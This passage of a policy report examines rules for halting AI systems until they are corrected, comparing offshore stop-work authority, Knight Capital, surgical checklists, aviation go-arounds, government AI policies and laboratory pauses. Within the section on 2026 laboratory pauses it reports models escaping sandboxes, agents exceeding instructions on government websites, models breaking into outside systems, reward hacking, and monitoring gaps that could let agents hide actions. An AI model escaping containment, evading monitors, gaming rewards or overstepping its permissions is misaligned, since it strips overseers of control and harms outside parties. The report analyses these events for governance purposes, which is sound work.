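Managers may also halt payments to protect themselves. A manager who lets the $240,000 go to a fraudster has her name on the approval, whereas if she delays a genuine payment, the supplier complains and most people soon forget. She might reasonably want a halt even when the chance of fraud is 0.01 per cent, although it would save the company only $14.40 on average and cost it $100.

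Htin describes a related problem in court, where it is easy to conclude after an accident that someone must have failed to take a precaution. Applying this to managers is an inference, and blame doesn't always encourage caution. Htin also describes social workers who are blamed if they override an algorithm and a tragedy follows, or if they follow it and it discriminates. Some of them might decide that following the algorithm is safer for their careers.

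Ordinary risk reports could make this bias worse. BIS recommends that they cover breaches of the bank's risk appetite, emerging risks, significant losses and relevant outside events. The list doesn't include the cost of work that controls have delayed. A board that sees losses but not delays will probably think more halts are better. The company could correct this by recording how long each halt lasted and what it cost, including to the supplier.

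### Decisions that should wait

The case for halting the supplier payment still holds despite these objections, because the loss would be large and hard to recover, and a phone call could settle the main question within hours. The same reasoning supports halting a permanent deletion when the company will soon know whether it needs the data, or the first payments in a large batch after a software change.

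The case for stopping by default doesn't support halting every $500 invoice. Those should go through under a class acceptance with a current owner and a limit on the total. Nor does it support an automatic halt on the insulin device. Someone with medical authority should decide in advance what the device does when it can't reach a clinician.

The two arguments can also lead to different decisions. Suppose a $20,000 invoice goes to a long-confirmed account, but the person who owned such payments has left. If the chance of harm is 0.2 per cent, a review saves $24 on average and costs $100, so the company should pay under the cost rule. Under the ownership argument it should wait, because nobody has accepted the risk. The company should halt the first such invoice and use the halt to appoint an owner, who can then accept the risk of later ones as a class. Spending the $100 once is worthwhile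 because it fixes the register for every similar invoice, but spending it on each invoice would be wasteful.

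## What have older industries learned about stopping work?

Offshore oil and gas companies in the United States must decide in advance who can stop a job and who can restart it. Their rules are the closest precedent for a halt-until-corrected rule. Share trading, surgery and aviation offer evidence of what happens when a stop is missing, becomes routine, or depends on someone choosing to use it.

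### Stopping and restarting work offshore

The offshore rules, 30 CFR 250.1930 and 250.1931, are US federal regulations that date from 2013. The first gives everyone on site *stop-work authority*, which is the authority and responsibility to stop work or decline a task when there is an imminent risk of death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. They must be able to do this without fear of reprisal. Anyone who receives an order to stop must comply immediately, and the person in charge of the job must make sure it stops in an orderly and safe way.

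Only the person who holds *ultimate work authority* on the facility can let work resume, after determining that the danger doesn't exist or no longer exists. The rule therefore covers both false alarms and corrected hazards. The company must put the decision in writing as soon as practicable.

Each company needs a process for identifying the person with ultimate work authority, and its safety programme must define who is in charge at all times. Everyone on site must know who that is, including when responsibility passes to someone else. If several facilities work together, such as a drilling rig attached to a production platform, one person must have authority over the whole operation.

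These rules require someone to be in charge, but unlike a halt-until-corrected rule, they don't make a vacancy in itself a reason to stop work. They also set a higher threshold for danger. An offshore worker needs an imminent risk to stop work, whereas an unconfirmed bank account is enough to halt the supplier payment.

The United Steelworkers union uses a broader definition. *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (Sallman and Engler, 2022) describes a right for workers to stop unsafe work until someone has thoroughly investigated and abated the "potential hazard". This is closer to a halt-until-corrected rule than the federal rule is, because the federal rule lets the person with ultimate work authority judge whether the danger has passed and doesn't require that person to be independent of the job's budget or schedule. The offshore regulations are stricter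 about defective equipment, however. If equipment is outside the manufacturer's recommended limits, the company must correct it before using it again.

### Do workers use the power?

The evidence is mostly opinions and surveys, not counts of dangerous jobs that workers did or didn't stop. The National Academies of Sciences held a two-day workshop on the subject in Houston, with around 100 invited delegates, according to Energy Voice. One participant, Shah, said people do use their stop-work authority without being punished for it. But he acknowledged in the National Academies account that stories spread about workers who lost their jobs, not about those who kept them. Workers who believe the stories they hear may be less likely to stop work.

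The National Academies also recorded an observation by another participant, Macrae, that employees in the Gulf of Mexico tend not to question authority. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* mentions a survey in which many employees feared retaliation for stopping work. Workers may still fear retaliation even when a regulation forbids it.

Companies usually try to encourage stopping through assertiveness training and written policies. However, *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) cites earlier focus groups in which these measures didn't necessarily address the most common influences on the decision to stop. The focus groups also found that stopping takes different forms. This makes stops hard to count, since a crew that notices a danger and switches to a safer method may never record one.

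Publicity might make people more likely to use stop buttons. After the escalator death near Boston described earlier, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use them. Perez reports that the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, and this time someone used the stop button within about two minutes. One incident can't establish that the campaign worked. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after a rider died, strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

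### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Staff at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, could see that something was wrong but had no procedure for stopping it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the sequence of events.

Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't test whether the function still worked.

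In late July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the code to one server, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check.

On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The eighth server then began filling customers' orders over and over, because its old code no longer stopped once an order was filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight eventually lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

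Senior staff noticed large positions building up in one of Knight's accounts when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't display it, and Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second, which is too fast for a person to react but not for software.

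Knight's technology staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse. If Knight had disconnected the router first, a mistaken correction would have wasted time without causing more bad trades. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

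The SEC had adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to the market to have controls reasonably designed to prevent orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and erroneous orders, such as duplicates or orders outside set limits on price and size. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

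Knight checked for erroneous orders mostly before they reached the router, but the error arose inside the router. An accounts-payable gate would have the same weakness if it checked an invoice on arrival but not the payment instruction that the assistant later sent to the bank.

Naming a senior executive as responsible didn't solve the problem either. Knight's chief executive signed a certification in March 2012, but because of a drafting error it referred only to "processes" and didn't state that the controls complied. Even if worded correctly, it wouldn't have specified when the staff on duty should disconnect the router.

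Knight had also corrected an earlier failure too narrowly. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the system involved but didn't consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. According to the SEC (2013), Knight agreed after the 2012 losses to pay $12 million to settle the first case under the market access rule, without admitting or denying the findings.

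### Pausing before surgery

The surgical safety checklist requires a pause before an act that nobody can fully undo. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items and three pauses: before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team confirms details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation for every patient, so the checklist is a static stop in SAS's terms.

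Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009). At eight hospitals in eight countries, they compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 who had it afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the complication rate from 11 to 7 per cent. The study had no separate control group, so other changes at the hospitals could explain some of the improvement. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew researchers were observing them.

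*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) found much smaller falls in deaths and complications. It compared about 109,000 operations in the three months before 101 hospitals adopted checklists with about 106,000 in the three months after. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Chance could explain both changes. The checklists may still have helped, because the results are compatible with a fall of up to about a fifth in the odds of death, though not with the near halving that Haynes and colleagues found.

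One likely reason for the difference is that Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve. Their death rate before the checklist was already lower than the rate Haynes and colleagues measured after it. In the earlier study, the death rate fell most in the four hospitals in lower-income countries, from 2.1 to 1.0 per cent. In the other four, it fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which could have been chance.

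The hospitals may also have used the checklist differently. Haynes and colleagues worked with local teams to introduce it, whereas Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it, and the hospitals claimed nearly complete compliance. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued in an editorial alongside the Ontario study that the checklist had probably failed because staff weren't really using it. He may be right, but Urbach and colleagues didn't observe the operations, and a supporter of checklists could explain away any disappointing result in the same way.

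A company could make Ontario's possible mistake by counting the payments with a tick beside "account confirmed", because a clerk who is behind can tick the box without ringing anyone. Requiring a record of each call, like the one the clerk made in the supplier example, would make this harder, and a manager could check a few of the calls.

### Why pilots continue to land

Pilots can abandon a landing by climbing away and trying again, which is called a *go-around*. Airlines typically require one if the approach is unstable below a set height, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too far from its correct path. Perez reports that pilots go around in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches.

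Perez took this figure from *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report to the Flight Safety Foundation. Blajev and Curtis report that 95 to 97 per cent of crews continue to land, citing a 2011 review by James Burin and work by Klinect and Pursey rather than their own measurements. *Inspiring the Decision to Go Around* (Smith, Jameson and Curtis, 2013) also relies on Burin's review, which he presented at a Foundation safety seminar. A Foundation column instead cites studies by Airbus and the US Federal Aviation Administration, and puts the go-around rate at 2 to 3 per cent.

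Some of these sources may share data, so their agreement doesn't necessarily confirm the 3 per cent figure, which later papers such as *Development of Possible Go-Around Criteria for Transport Aircraft* repeat. It is safer to say that industry studies from around 2011 found that crews went around in roughly 2 to 5 per cent of unstable approaches than to treat 3 per cent as a current measurement. Even at 5 per cent, crews would usually not have followed the rule. If 4,000 of every 100,000 approaches were unstable, crews would have continued to land in at least 3,800 of them.

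Smith and colleagues surveyed more than 2,300 pilots and found that those who had continued an unstable approach recalled perceiving far less risk than those who had gone around. The pilots who continued also credited their own experience and a capable crew. Many pilots disagreed with the go-around rule. In an experiment within the survey, more than 80 per cent saw no need to go around at 1,000 feet when the aircraft was 10 knots above its target speed.

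Companies did little to change the minds of pilots who had continued to land after an unstable approach. These pilots said their employers had neither clearly criticised nor supported the decision. Most unstable approaches don't end in an accident, so each safe landing can make the rule seem less necessary. The pilots still had doubts afterwards, and were more likely than those who had abandoned the approach to say they had taken a needless risk.

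The pilots' scepticism about the rule has some basis. According to Blajev and Curtis, crews report that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Over 16 years, just over half of the accidents in which an aircraft left the runway on landing followed a fully stable approach. The existing criteria therefore miss many dangerous landings, and Blajev and Curtis accept that the criteria may also require go-arounds when the risk is very low.

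Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around could prevent 54 per cent of all accidents, but this may be too high. They appear to have multiplied the share of runway excursions that were avoidable (83 per cent) by the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing (65 per cent). Excursions made up only 33 per cent of accidents, and using that figure instead would reduce the estimate to about 27 per cent. Elsewhere in the report, however, they say a go-around could have prevented more than 80 per cent of all approach and landing accidents, which would support the higher estimate.

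They recommend revising the criteria, setting targets for compliance and following up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. They also think automated alerts could be the most effective single improvement, because alerts depend less on the pilot's impression of the risk. The pilot still has to decide what to do after an alert, and can't wait indefinitely in the air.

### What transfers to AI-assisted decisions

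The offshore division of authority suits the supplier payment well. Anyone who suspects fraud should be able to halt the payment, including a junior clerk or a warehouse worker who knows the supplier, but only the decision owner should be able to release it. The cost rule supports this arrangement for large payments, where a mistaken halt costs far less than a fraud. The company should also protect people who halt a payment that turns out to be genuine.

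Offshore companies must also name one person to oversee facilities that work together. A company could do the same for a chain of AI agents. If purchasing runs the agent that updates supplier records and finance runs the one that pays invoices, someone should have authority over both.

Lack of authority seems to be a common problem with AI systems already in use. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 AI incidents, and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 he retained. For economic harms such as fraud, someone often had a practical way to intervene but no clear authority to use it. For physical harms, the technical means to intervene was usually missing. The incidents were publicly reported and classified by AI models, so the percentages may not hold for AI systems in general.

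Relying on people to notice the danger transfers poorly to AI-assisted decisions. An offshore worker may smell gas or see a damaged cable, but a fraudster's account number looks like any other. Giving every employee the right to halt the payment helps little if none of them can see what is wrong with it. The gate has to compare the account with the company's records. Fear of reprisal can't keep the gate from halting a payment, though a manager tired of delays can still ask someone to loosen it.

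Automated systems can also leave people less time to step in. A surgical team can pause before an incision, and a pilot usually has at least a few seconds to decide, but Knight's router made about 1,500 trades in one second. An AI agent that sends thousands of payments could do most of its damage before anyone reads an alert, so the halt has to be automatic.

The surgical checklist can't be copied for AI-assisted decisions because there are too many of them. In Urbach and colleagues' study, the Ontario hospitals averaged about 12 operations a day each, few enough to pause briefly before each one. If staff spent a minute on each of 10,000 AI-assisted decisions a day, the company would need about 21 people doing nothing else for eight hours, and they would probably soon start ticking boxes without checking.

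Work in older industries often can't be stopped as safely as an invoice can be left unpaid. An aircraft must land before it runs out of fuel, an anaesthetised patient can't wait for days, and a chemical plant may become more dangerous if it stops abruptly. Designers of AI systems that control equipment or treat patients therefore have more to learn from aviation, where crews must weigh the risk of stopping against the risk of continuing.

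## What do governments and AI laboratories require?

If an important AI system performs badly, US federal agencies must plan to stop using it "until actions are taken to achieve compliance" with government policy. This requirement, one of the closest official matches to a halt-until-corrected rule, comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The document is memorandum M-25-21 of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. If an agency can't reduce the risk properly, it must give the system up.

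The duty covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on matters such as civil rights, housing, credit, health or critical infrastructure. A system can be high-impact even if a human oversees its decisions. A model that helps decide who gets housing aid would qualify, but an assistant that pays an agency's suppliers probably wouldn't.

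AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, lists the OMB memorandum as enacted (*Memo 25-21*, 2025). OMB can replace it without a vote in Congress, as it did with the previous version.

### An ownership trigger in US policy

Agencies had a year to document seven minimum practices for each high-impact use. They must test the AI beforehand, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate, and collect feedback. If a use doesn't comply, the agency must safely discontinue that AI function, even if nothing has gone wrong.

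The person who accepts the risk must sign the impact assessment. Together, these provisions amount to an ownership trigger, because a use that nobody has signed for doesn't comply and the agency must stop it. Vought doesn't say this explicitly. The trigger applies to a whole use of AI, so an agency could have a valid signature for its housing model and still have nobody who owns the decision about a particular family. Agencies must update the assessment periodically, but the acceptance doesn't lapse when the signer leaves.

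Each agency must also have a chief AI officer, who oversees compliance. If the post becomes vacant, the agency must notify OMB within 30 days, according to AGORA's copy of the text. A vacancy alone doesn't require the agency to stop using any AI.

The chief AI officer can override a minimum practice for a particular system by issuing a waiver, but must first conclude in writing that following the practice would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The officer can't delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must normally publish a summary. These are strong safeguards, but one waiver could cover thousands of decisions, while the finance director's override in the supplier example covers a single payment.

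Pilot projects are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. Agencies must still apply the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people opt out. The exemption makes sense for a real trial, but the memorandum sets no maximum length, so a pilot could gradually become part of daily operations, as LSI warned about trials in general.

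Agencies largely enforce these rules themselves. They report to OMB, but the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a family that the model wrongly rejected couldn't use the memorandum to force a halt.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides the duty to stop a high-risk system between its supplier (the *provider*) and the organisation that uses it (the *deployer*). Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that a human overseer can interrupt it and bring it to a safe halt. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority that supervises the market.

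Suppose a bank uses another company's AI system to score loan applicants, and staff notice that it has started rejecting nearly everyone from one district. The bank has to decide for itself whether this justifies suspending the system. As Perez points out, the provider writes the instructions the bank uses to monitor the system, and the bank can't inspect the model independently. Public authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a system, but they can't use the stop button themselves.

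After a stop, the Act also doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has ceased to run, or the bank to meet any stated condition before using the system again. A bank that assigned nobody to oversee the system would break Article 26, but the article doesn't require the bank to suspend the system for that reason.

The duty to stop the system can move to a company that is less able to stop it. The bank legally becomes the provider if it substantially modifies the scoring system, although the original developer may still run the underlying model. The developer must then cooperate with the bank and give it reasonable technical access. Perez objects that these duties are mainly about checking that the system meets the Act's requirements, not about stopping it.

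An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring and hiring, and the second to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Paying a supplier isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so the company in the running example would probably never have these duties.

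### Singapore's framework for AI agents

Singapore's guidance does fit the supplier payment. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends human approval at "significant checkpoints" in an AI agent's work. Version 1.5, which IMDA published in May and updated in June, lists payments as an example of an irreversible action and editing sensitive data as an example of a high-stakes one. A company that followed the framework would need approval both to change the supplier's bank details and to send the $240,000. It would also require approval for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database it doesn't need for its task.

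The framework also nearly covers the ownership trigger. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable, or when an agent attempts something new for which no approval policy exists. In the supplier example, a request sent to the departed employee would go unanswered and the payment would stay blocked. But this default blocks the payment only if nobody replies. If the request went to a shared mailbox and a clerk without the authority to approve it clicked "accept", the payment would go through.

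To detect careless approval, IMDA recommends that companies track how quickly reviewers respond and how often they reject or change an agent's proposals. Companies can also require reviewers to justify their decisions on high-risk actions in writing. Like O'Reilly's design, IMDA's framework favours enforcing limits outside the agent.

One of the framework's case studies describes how long approvals last in CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding assistant. CodeBuddy needs permission to edit a file, and that permission expires at the end of the session. Permission to run a type of command can last indefinitely within a project, so programmers don't have to approve the same harmless command repeatedly, but CodeBuddy prompts the user again if a later command looks suspicious. In accounts payable, this lasting permission would resemble the standing grant that let the assistant keep editing supplier records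 after the tidying had finished.

When monitoring detects a serious problem, IMDA suggests halting the agent until a human can assess it. Organisations have to decide for themselves what the reviewer must establish before the agent restarts. They have no legal duty to follow the framework. Singapore had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, according to Perez.

### Forty instruments and four questions

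Few governments have gone further. Perez's survey covers laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies whose main purpose is to govern AI. It leaves out laws that regulate an existing activity in which people now use AI, such as driving, and laws that only ban a type of output, such as deepfakes. For each instrument, Perez recorded whether it gives a public authority the power to order a halt, requires a private party to carry one out, or requires developers to build in the ability to stop.

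The seven instruments with binding requirements work as follows:

- **The EU AI Act** requires a built-in means of stopping high-risk systems and obliges deployers to suspend risky ones.
- **Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence** requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets state agencies order a suspension.
- **South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization** lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life.
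- **South Korea's Framework Act on AI** lets a minister order a company to cease or correct a breach of its safety duties.
- **China's 2023 measures on generative AI** require providers to stop producing and transmitting illegal content.
- **China's 2026 measures on human-like AI** require providers to limit or stop a service when they discover a major security threat.
- **California's AI Transparency Act** makes a provider revoke the licence of a customer who has disabled the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated.

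The total of forty makes binding stop rules look slightly rarer than they are, because Perez counts thirteen similar US state laws on companion chatbots separately, and none of them contains a stop. If those laws counted as one, the figure would be seven of 28, or a quarter. Perez acknowledges that the list is probably not exhaustive. But only three of the seven provide a way to stop a running system: the EU's, Vietnam's and South Korea's older act. The other four halt a service, a licence or a violation.

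None of the seven makes a missing decision owner an immediate reason to stop. South Korea's newer act comes closest because it requires providers of high-impact AI to assign people to manage and oversee it. If a provider assigned nobody, a minister could order it to stop or correct the breach. But the minister would have to investigate first, and the system could make many decisions in the meantime.

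Perez argues that any rule on stopping must answer four questions: what the technology allows someone to stop, who has the authority to stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts in deciding. The table applies these questions to the three policies described above and adds a row on resuming.

| Question | M-25-21 | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
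| What can someone stop? | An agency's use of an AI function | A whole high-risk system | One action, or the agent |
| Who can stop it? | The agency | The human overseer or the deployer | The approver, or software if nobody can approve |
| What justifies a stop? | Poor performance or a missing practice | Reason to consider that the system may present a risk | High stakes, irreversibility, odd behaviour or an unreachable approver |
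| Whose knowledge counts? | Mainly the agency's, including an independent reviewer on its staff | Mainly the provider's and the deployer's | Trained reviewers' and automated monitors' |
| What allows it to resume? | Compliance with the memorandum | Nothing specified | A human's approval or assessment |

A good halt rule has to bring in knowledge from outside. Anyone standing beside an escalator can see that a person is trapped, but an AI system's developer usually knows the most about its dangers and also profits from keeping it running. In accounts payable, the supplier has the best evidence but no access to the company's software, and the phone call brings that evidence in.

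### When may a stopped system restart?

No instrument in Perez's survey specifies who may authorise a return to service or what evidence they need. This is the survey's most important finding for a halt-until-corrected rule, because a stop with no condition for resuming can end as soon as someone finds it inconvenient.

M-25-21, which isn't among the forty instruments, does set a condition for resuming use of a system, which is compliance. This is useful because a reviewer can check compliance against a list of required practices. The weakness is that the agency that wants to resume using the system also decides whether it has complied.

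The US order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to withdraw two models for all users shows how a fuller process could work. The government had cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic trained a classifier, a separate model that screens requests, to block it. The government validated the correction, and access returned in stages that finished on 1 July, 19 days after the order. No law required any of these steps. Anthropic had disputed the need for the halt, arguing that the bypass was narrow and already known and that other public models had similar abilities. The two sides could still agree on a correction because the government had identified a specific defect.

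Perez proposes letting governments order emergency halts to prevent serious, imminent harm. Each order would include the reasons for the halt, the conditions for resuming the activity, and who may certify that those conditions have been met. It would expire after a short time unless the government showed again that it was necessary. Expiry makes sense for a government order, though a payment gate shouldn't lift a halt merely because time has passed. Unlike a company that halts its own payment, an official who shuts down someone else's business doesn't bear much of the loss, and might otherwise leave the order in place indefinitely.

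Two American bills include parts of a halt-until-corrected rule. California's PAUSE Act, which never became law, would have stopped a companion chatbot from replying after a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation and decided what to do. This is very close to a halt-until-corrected rule, though the moderator would have worked for the chatbot's operator. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to suspend or shut down an AI system after a defined incident, but it sets no conditions for resuming.

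### The laboratories' pledges

The leading AI laboratories have written policies on when they would stop work, but these mostly cover developing or releasing a model. According to Perez, none of the policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provides for halting a model that is already running.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to stop developing any model that reaches the "Critical" threshold for a dangerous capability until it has specified safeguards that meet a matching standard. In August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this threshold for cyberattacks. It paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger security controls and continued the rest. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026) and AFP. A pledge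 that depends on safeguards may therefore require only a partial stop, or none if the safeguards are ready in time. A halt-until-corrected rule should work this way, provided that someone other than the developer checks the safeguards.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it wouldn't pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor gave the reason in its headline, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The argument for such a change is that if one laboratory stops alone, a less careful one may overtake it, so the pause makes nobody safer.

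That argument has some force, but it makes the pause depend on competitors' progress rather than on the defect. A model with inadequate safeguards doesn't become safer when a competitor catches up. If every laboratory adopted the same exception, none would have to pause in a close race, when they would be most tempted to neglect safety. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, called its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). But Perez notes that the July version of Anthropic's policy still commits the company to delay development and deployment as needed in two of the three competitive situations it describes.

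### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

Transformer's headline was premature, because both companies stopped work voluntarily later in the year. OpenAI announced its first major pause on 18 August. It paused because an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment in which OpenAI was testing it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI moved resources to safety work. It also slowed the release of new models, citing concerns about security and about whether its models behaved as intended (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*).

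OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it was preparing for release. This was narrower than some headlines suggested. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

A second pause followed within a month. Early reports gave a different cause from OpenAI's later account. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian news report, links the pause to AI agents that had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

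It is unclear from the timing which of these led to the pause. Teknisk Ukeblad reports that OpenAI decided to pause training a few hours after disclosing that it was investigating the incidents on government websites. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training resumed on 1 October after a pause that OpenAI says lasted 11 days, so the pause began around 20 September.

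This time OpenAI stopped both training and internal use of its most capable models. It publicly promised not to resume until it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. Teknisk Ukeblad reported that OpenAI expected to need more pauses as the technology developed.

The September pause followed a halt-until-corrected rule fairly closely. OpenAI tightened its security and then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and some of them reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, blocked internet access and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed. OpenAI found no easy route to the internet that agents could have used while evading its monitors, according to the statement quoted by The Tribune.

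The release is harder to assess, because OpenAI set the condition, ran the tests and decided that it had passed. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. OpenAI's fixes may well have worked, but it judged its own release, as if the clerk in the supplier example who wanted the invoice paid had also confirmed the account and released the money.

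OpenAI has since resumed releasing models. It postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, and released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

### Anthropic's halts

Anthropic stopped some of its work earlier than OpenAI but didn't announce it at the time. In February 2026 it undid part of a model's training after finding that the model had learned to earn rewards without doing the task properly. In April it froze some of its reinforcement learning environments. Perez notes that the company disclosed both steps only at the end of August. Until then, outsiders couldn't know about a halt or judge whether Anthropic had good reason to lift it.

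*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) also reported that Anthropic had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, the company had revealed that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. Exame reports that Anthropic said in November it had tightened its evaluation rules and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access.

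On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. No incident prompted this halt, the company's most recent. The delay runs from November to January and will last at least six weeks, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects are continuing, which will make up for some of the lost time.

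This delay resembles a halt for missing evidence more than a halt for a known violation. Anthropic decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of safety than it could yet meet. It moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, and says it has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. That number doesn't show how many serious vulnerabilities remain. A stated test, such as having outside experts try and fail to steal a model, would be a better condition for resuming than the company's own judgment that it is ready.

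Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors, to slow a cycle in which each model speeds up the development of the next. He had recommended 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the shorter period to competition and investor pressure. Unlike a halt-until-corrected rule, the waiting period ends after 14 days whether or not anyone has learned anything about the model. It would work better as a minimum, with a named person then deciding whether the evidence is good enough to proceed.

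As of late November, neither company had announced a general suspension of releases, according to Exame. About a week later, UNN reported that Anthropic had suspended public releases of new frontier models, though it gave no date or condition for resuming.

Amodei doesn't think voluntary halts are enough. He wants US law to require a risk assessment before each training run, before a company uses a new model internally, and before the model's release. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of one that was too dangerous. Such a law would remove one weakness of the 2026 halts, in which the company that wanted to resume also decided whether it could. It might not fill the gap Perez found in Amodei's similar September proposals, which address the pace of development but not how to stop a system already in operation.

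## What goes wrong when halts are used?

The most common failure is that nothing stops the system. When there is a halt, the agent may ignore it, a reviewer may lift it without checking, or the halt itself may cause harm.

### When nothing stops the system

Perez's incident study gives the best available evidence on missing halts. He took 1,480 entries from the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, and used 80 of them to develop questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then answered the questions for the other 1,400 entries without access to each other's answers. Perez resolved differences between their answers using rules he had fixed before he started resolving them.

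He excluded 187 incidents because AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. In 972 of these (80 per cent), nothing interrupted the harm while it was happening. A later withdrawal doesn't count as an interruption. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall hit a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but the harm had already happened.

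Something stopped the system in the other 241 incidents, usually an institution such as the company that ran it, a regulator or a court. An automatic cutoff inside the system accounted for only 32 of the stops.

Perez also asked what could have stopped the 972 systems that kept going. In 340 cases, someone had a usable way to stop the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but people lacked either the technical means or the legal or institutional authority to use means that already existed. Perez recorded which was missing.

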